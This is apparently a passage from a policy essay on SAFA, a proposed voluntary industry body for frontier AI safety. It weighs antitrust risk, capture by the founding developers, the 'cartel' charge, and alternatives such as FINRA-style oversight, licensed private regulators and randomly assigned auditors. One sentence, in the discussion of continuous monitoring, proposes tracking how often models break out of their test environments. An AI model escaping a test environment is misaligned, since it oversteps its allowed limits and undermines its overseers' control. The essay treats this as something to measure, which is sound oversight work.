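SAFA would have neither the compulsory membership nor the supervision. If it refused to approve a model, the developer could release the model anyway or leave SAFA. SAFA could give its rules some force through contracts, but these would bind only the members that signed them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Hassabis had said only that the system could quickly become mandatory once the tests worked.

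The lack of a statute also creates an antitrust problem, because American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Le360 reports that even a body founded by the industry alone would need legislation, partly to avoid accusations of collusion. That claim is probably too strong, since many private associations write technical standards without special legislation, and the antitrust risk depends on what SAFA does.

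SAFA would run little antitrust risk by publishing a method for testing whether a model can write malicious software, but much more if it denied a certificate to a competitor of its founders and customers then refused to buy the competitor's model. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards association's meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law. The Court also recognised that private standards can benefit consumers when the procedures keep interested members from biasing the result, so safeguards against capture would help protect SAFA in court.

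A coordinated slowdown would be harder to defend under antitrust law, because companies that agree to release fewer or weaker models are agreeing to limit what they sell. Acting for the sake of safety may not excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering was dangerous. Sacks had seen merit in Hassabis's proposal, but he warned of an AI cartel in September, after Dario Amodei called for slower development. Sacks urged each company to act alone, even if it slowed only itself, though few would do that while their competitors carried on.

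Congress could solve the problem by exempting certain safety agreements from antitrust law and having a public agency supervise them. Without an exemption, SAFA's lawyers may advise it against imposing any penalties. The chemical industry's association never expelled a firm from Responsible Care, partly because of antitrust risk.

### The case for an industry body

Supporters mainly argue that an industry body could keep up with the technology. Hassabis wanted to update the tests about every three months at first, and to drop those that models had learned to pass easily. A federal agency that had to propose each change, invite comments and defend it in court would struggle to match that pace.

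Expertise is also a strong argument for a self-regulatory body. The federal centre's $10 million would pay for ten researchers at $1 million each, with nothing left for computing. A body funded by the developers could hire far more people and test models on a much larger scale.

But the industry can provide money and knowledge without controlling the regulator. Congress could fund an AI regulator through a compulsory fee, as it does the audit regulator, the PCAOB, without letting developers choose the regulator's members. It has not done so, and the administration has little interest in regulation, so the realistic alternative to SAFA in the near future may be continued reliance on each developer's own promises. Even a weak body could improve on that by making developers report incidents in a common format.

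Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry safety group, was less hopeful. 李 reports their view that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public concern without solving the problem. All three companies behind SAFA also helped found the forum, so SAFA must do something the forum has not.

### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules, but in a blog post of 13 September, which The Straits Times quoted, he argued that the real disagreement was about who drafts them, who has a say in them and whom they protect. Gomez has an obvious interest, since Cohere would compete under any rules the larger companies wrote, but his argument could still be right.

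Capture could make SAFA too lenient towards its founders or too harsh towards their rivals. A lenient SAFA would drop a test that the founders' models kept failing, or accept an incident report that left out important facts. The public would bear the risk, while competitors might lose nothing or even benefit from the same leniency. A SAFA that shut out rivals might have very demanding rules, and its founders could truthfully cite them as evidence of high standards.

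Testing costs alone can shut out smaller companies. Suppose each new model needs $10 million of testing. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on testing one model, while a developer with $100 million would spend 10%. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most small firms from this, but a small firm would face the full cost as soon as it built a model capable enough to compete with the leaders'.

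Some rules would be useful but would also exclude some developers. Hassabis expects developers to help fix critical weaknesses found after release. OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer that has let people download its model cannot recall the copies. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would address a real danger, but it would also favour SAFA's founders, which keep their leading models on their own servers.

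To tell whether such a rule resulted from capture, outsiders would need to know who proposed it, what evidence of danger supported it, and whether the founders rejected a cheaper safeguard that open developers could have met. They would also need the results for every model tested. The cartel charge would be much stronger if the founders' models always passed and rivals with similar scores failed. If almost every model passed, the greater worry would be that the body was too lenient, though the models might also be safe.

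Opponents of SAFA have interests too. Meta releases some models for anyone to download. According to 李, Nvidia's chief executive also opposed the administration's plan. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and would lose business if development slowed. ETV Bharat describes Meta's position as leaving each company responsible for the safety of its own products, which would avoid a cartel because there would be no common rules.

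Gomez's company, Cohere, does accept some common rules. In November, Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic were among ten AI companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, together with six governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, though it was unclear how anyone would enforce them. Google and Meta had not signed.

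### A supplement to public regulation

Graham Steele raises a broader objection, drawn from financial regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he accepts that SROs could help regulate AI. But he argues that they must not replace public oversight, and he worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

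FINRA's history supports him, since the SEC had to step in when the NASD let dealers influence its discipline. It is less clear how his advice applies when there is little public regulation to supplement. A voluntary body could then give Congress an excuse to do nothing, or it could develop tests that a later law makes compulsory. Hassabis is counting on the tests becoming compulsory, but the three companies' plan does not commit them to supporting such a law.

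Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are more willing to work with the FINRA model in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, but would change much of its design. All three specialise in technology policy, and two have been senior AI officials at federal agencies. They compare developers paying for their own evaluation to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products, a system that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

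Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work three ways. Neutral funders would pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", with no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, so that results from different evaluators could be compared. Research institutes and civil-society groups would carry out the evaluations. This would make capture harder, because a company could not influence the standards by threatening to withdraw its money. However, Nguyen and colleagues do not identify the neutral funders, and a foundation or government could also use its money to influence the standards.

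They also want agreements in which developers commit money for several years and guarantee access to their models, including those used only inside the company, so that neither could be "quietly withdrawn". This would address the weakness in Hassabis's plan, which covers models shortly before release, and in OpenAI's agreements, which limit what each assessor can see.

The proposal to certify processes and continuous monitoring, instead of one model's score on one day, is harder to judge. It is true that a certificate can become outdated when the model changes. But Responsible Care's auditors also certified management systems, and researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents. Continuous monitoring might do better if it recorded what models did, such as how often they broke out of their test environments, and not just whether the company had a monitoring procedure.

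The body would also need strong security. If it had access to every leading developer's unreleased models, foreign spies would try to get in, and some of its findings could help attackers. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. They want these categories fixed before testing starts because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. That secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to detect leniency toward developers.

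### Private regulators with a government licence

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed replacing the single industry body with competing private regulators. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident, and license regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

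How the government pays or rewards these regulators matters a great deal. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models what happens when private regulators earn a reward only for catching unsafe behaviour. Developers behave well when they expect close scrutiny, so a good regulator catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing in better detection. Developers can then take risks again.

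In the model, the better approach is to reward private regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This way, regulators aren't penalised for deterring bad behaviour. But the government must be able to find what they missed, so it needs some technical staff of its own.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme, voluntary for developers, in which private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify them. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The original 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 also offered certified developers a legal defence in some lawsuits.

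Legal protection gives developers a reason to join, but it makes a certifier's leniency more harmful. If a certifier approves a careless developer, the developer becomes no safer, and people it injures may lose the right to compensation. The developer also has less reason to fear being sued, and that fear might have made it more careful. This could be capture in Carpenter and Moss's strong sense, where the public would be better off without the regulation.

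Competition for clients makes such leniency more likely, as it can among commercial ethics boards, and the small number of frontier developers increases the pressure. For example, a licensed regulator might have three clients that pay equal fees, one of which threatens to leave unless the regulator drops a difficult test. Refusing would lose the regulator a third of its income, while giving in would lose it all of its income, but only if the government found out and revoked its licence. On average, giving in would leave it with more income unless the chance of discovery was more than one in three. A regulator with 30 clients would lose only a thirtieth of its income by refusing, so even a one-in-20 chance of discovery would make refusal the better choice.

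Field evidence indicates that this kind of pressure affects inspectors and that governments can reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

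The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment alone achieved. Pollution from a chimney is also much easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model. But a government could assign licensed regulators to AI developers in the same way. Regulators would then have less reason to please developers. They would also compete less for clients, and Clark and Hadfield expected that competition to drive them to improve.
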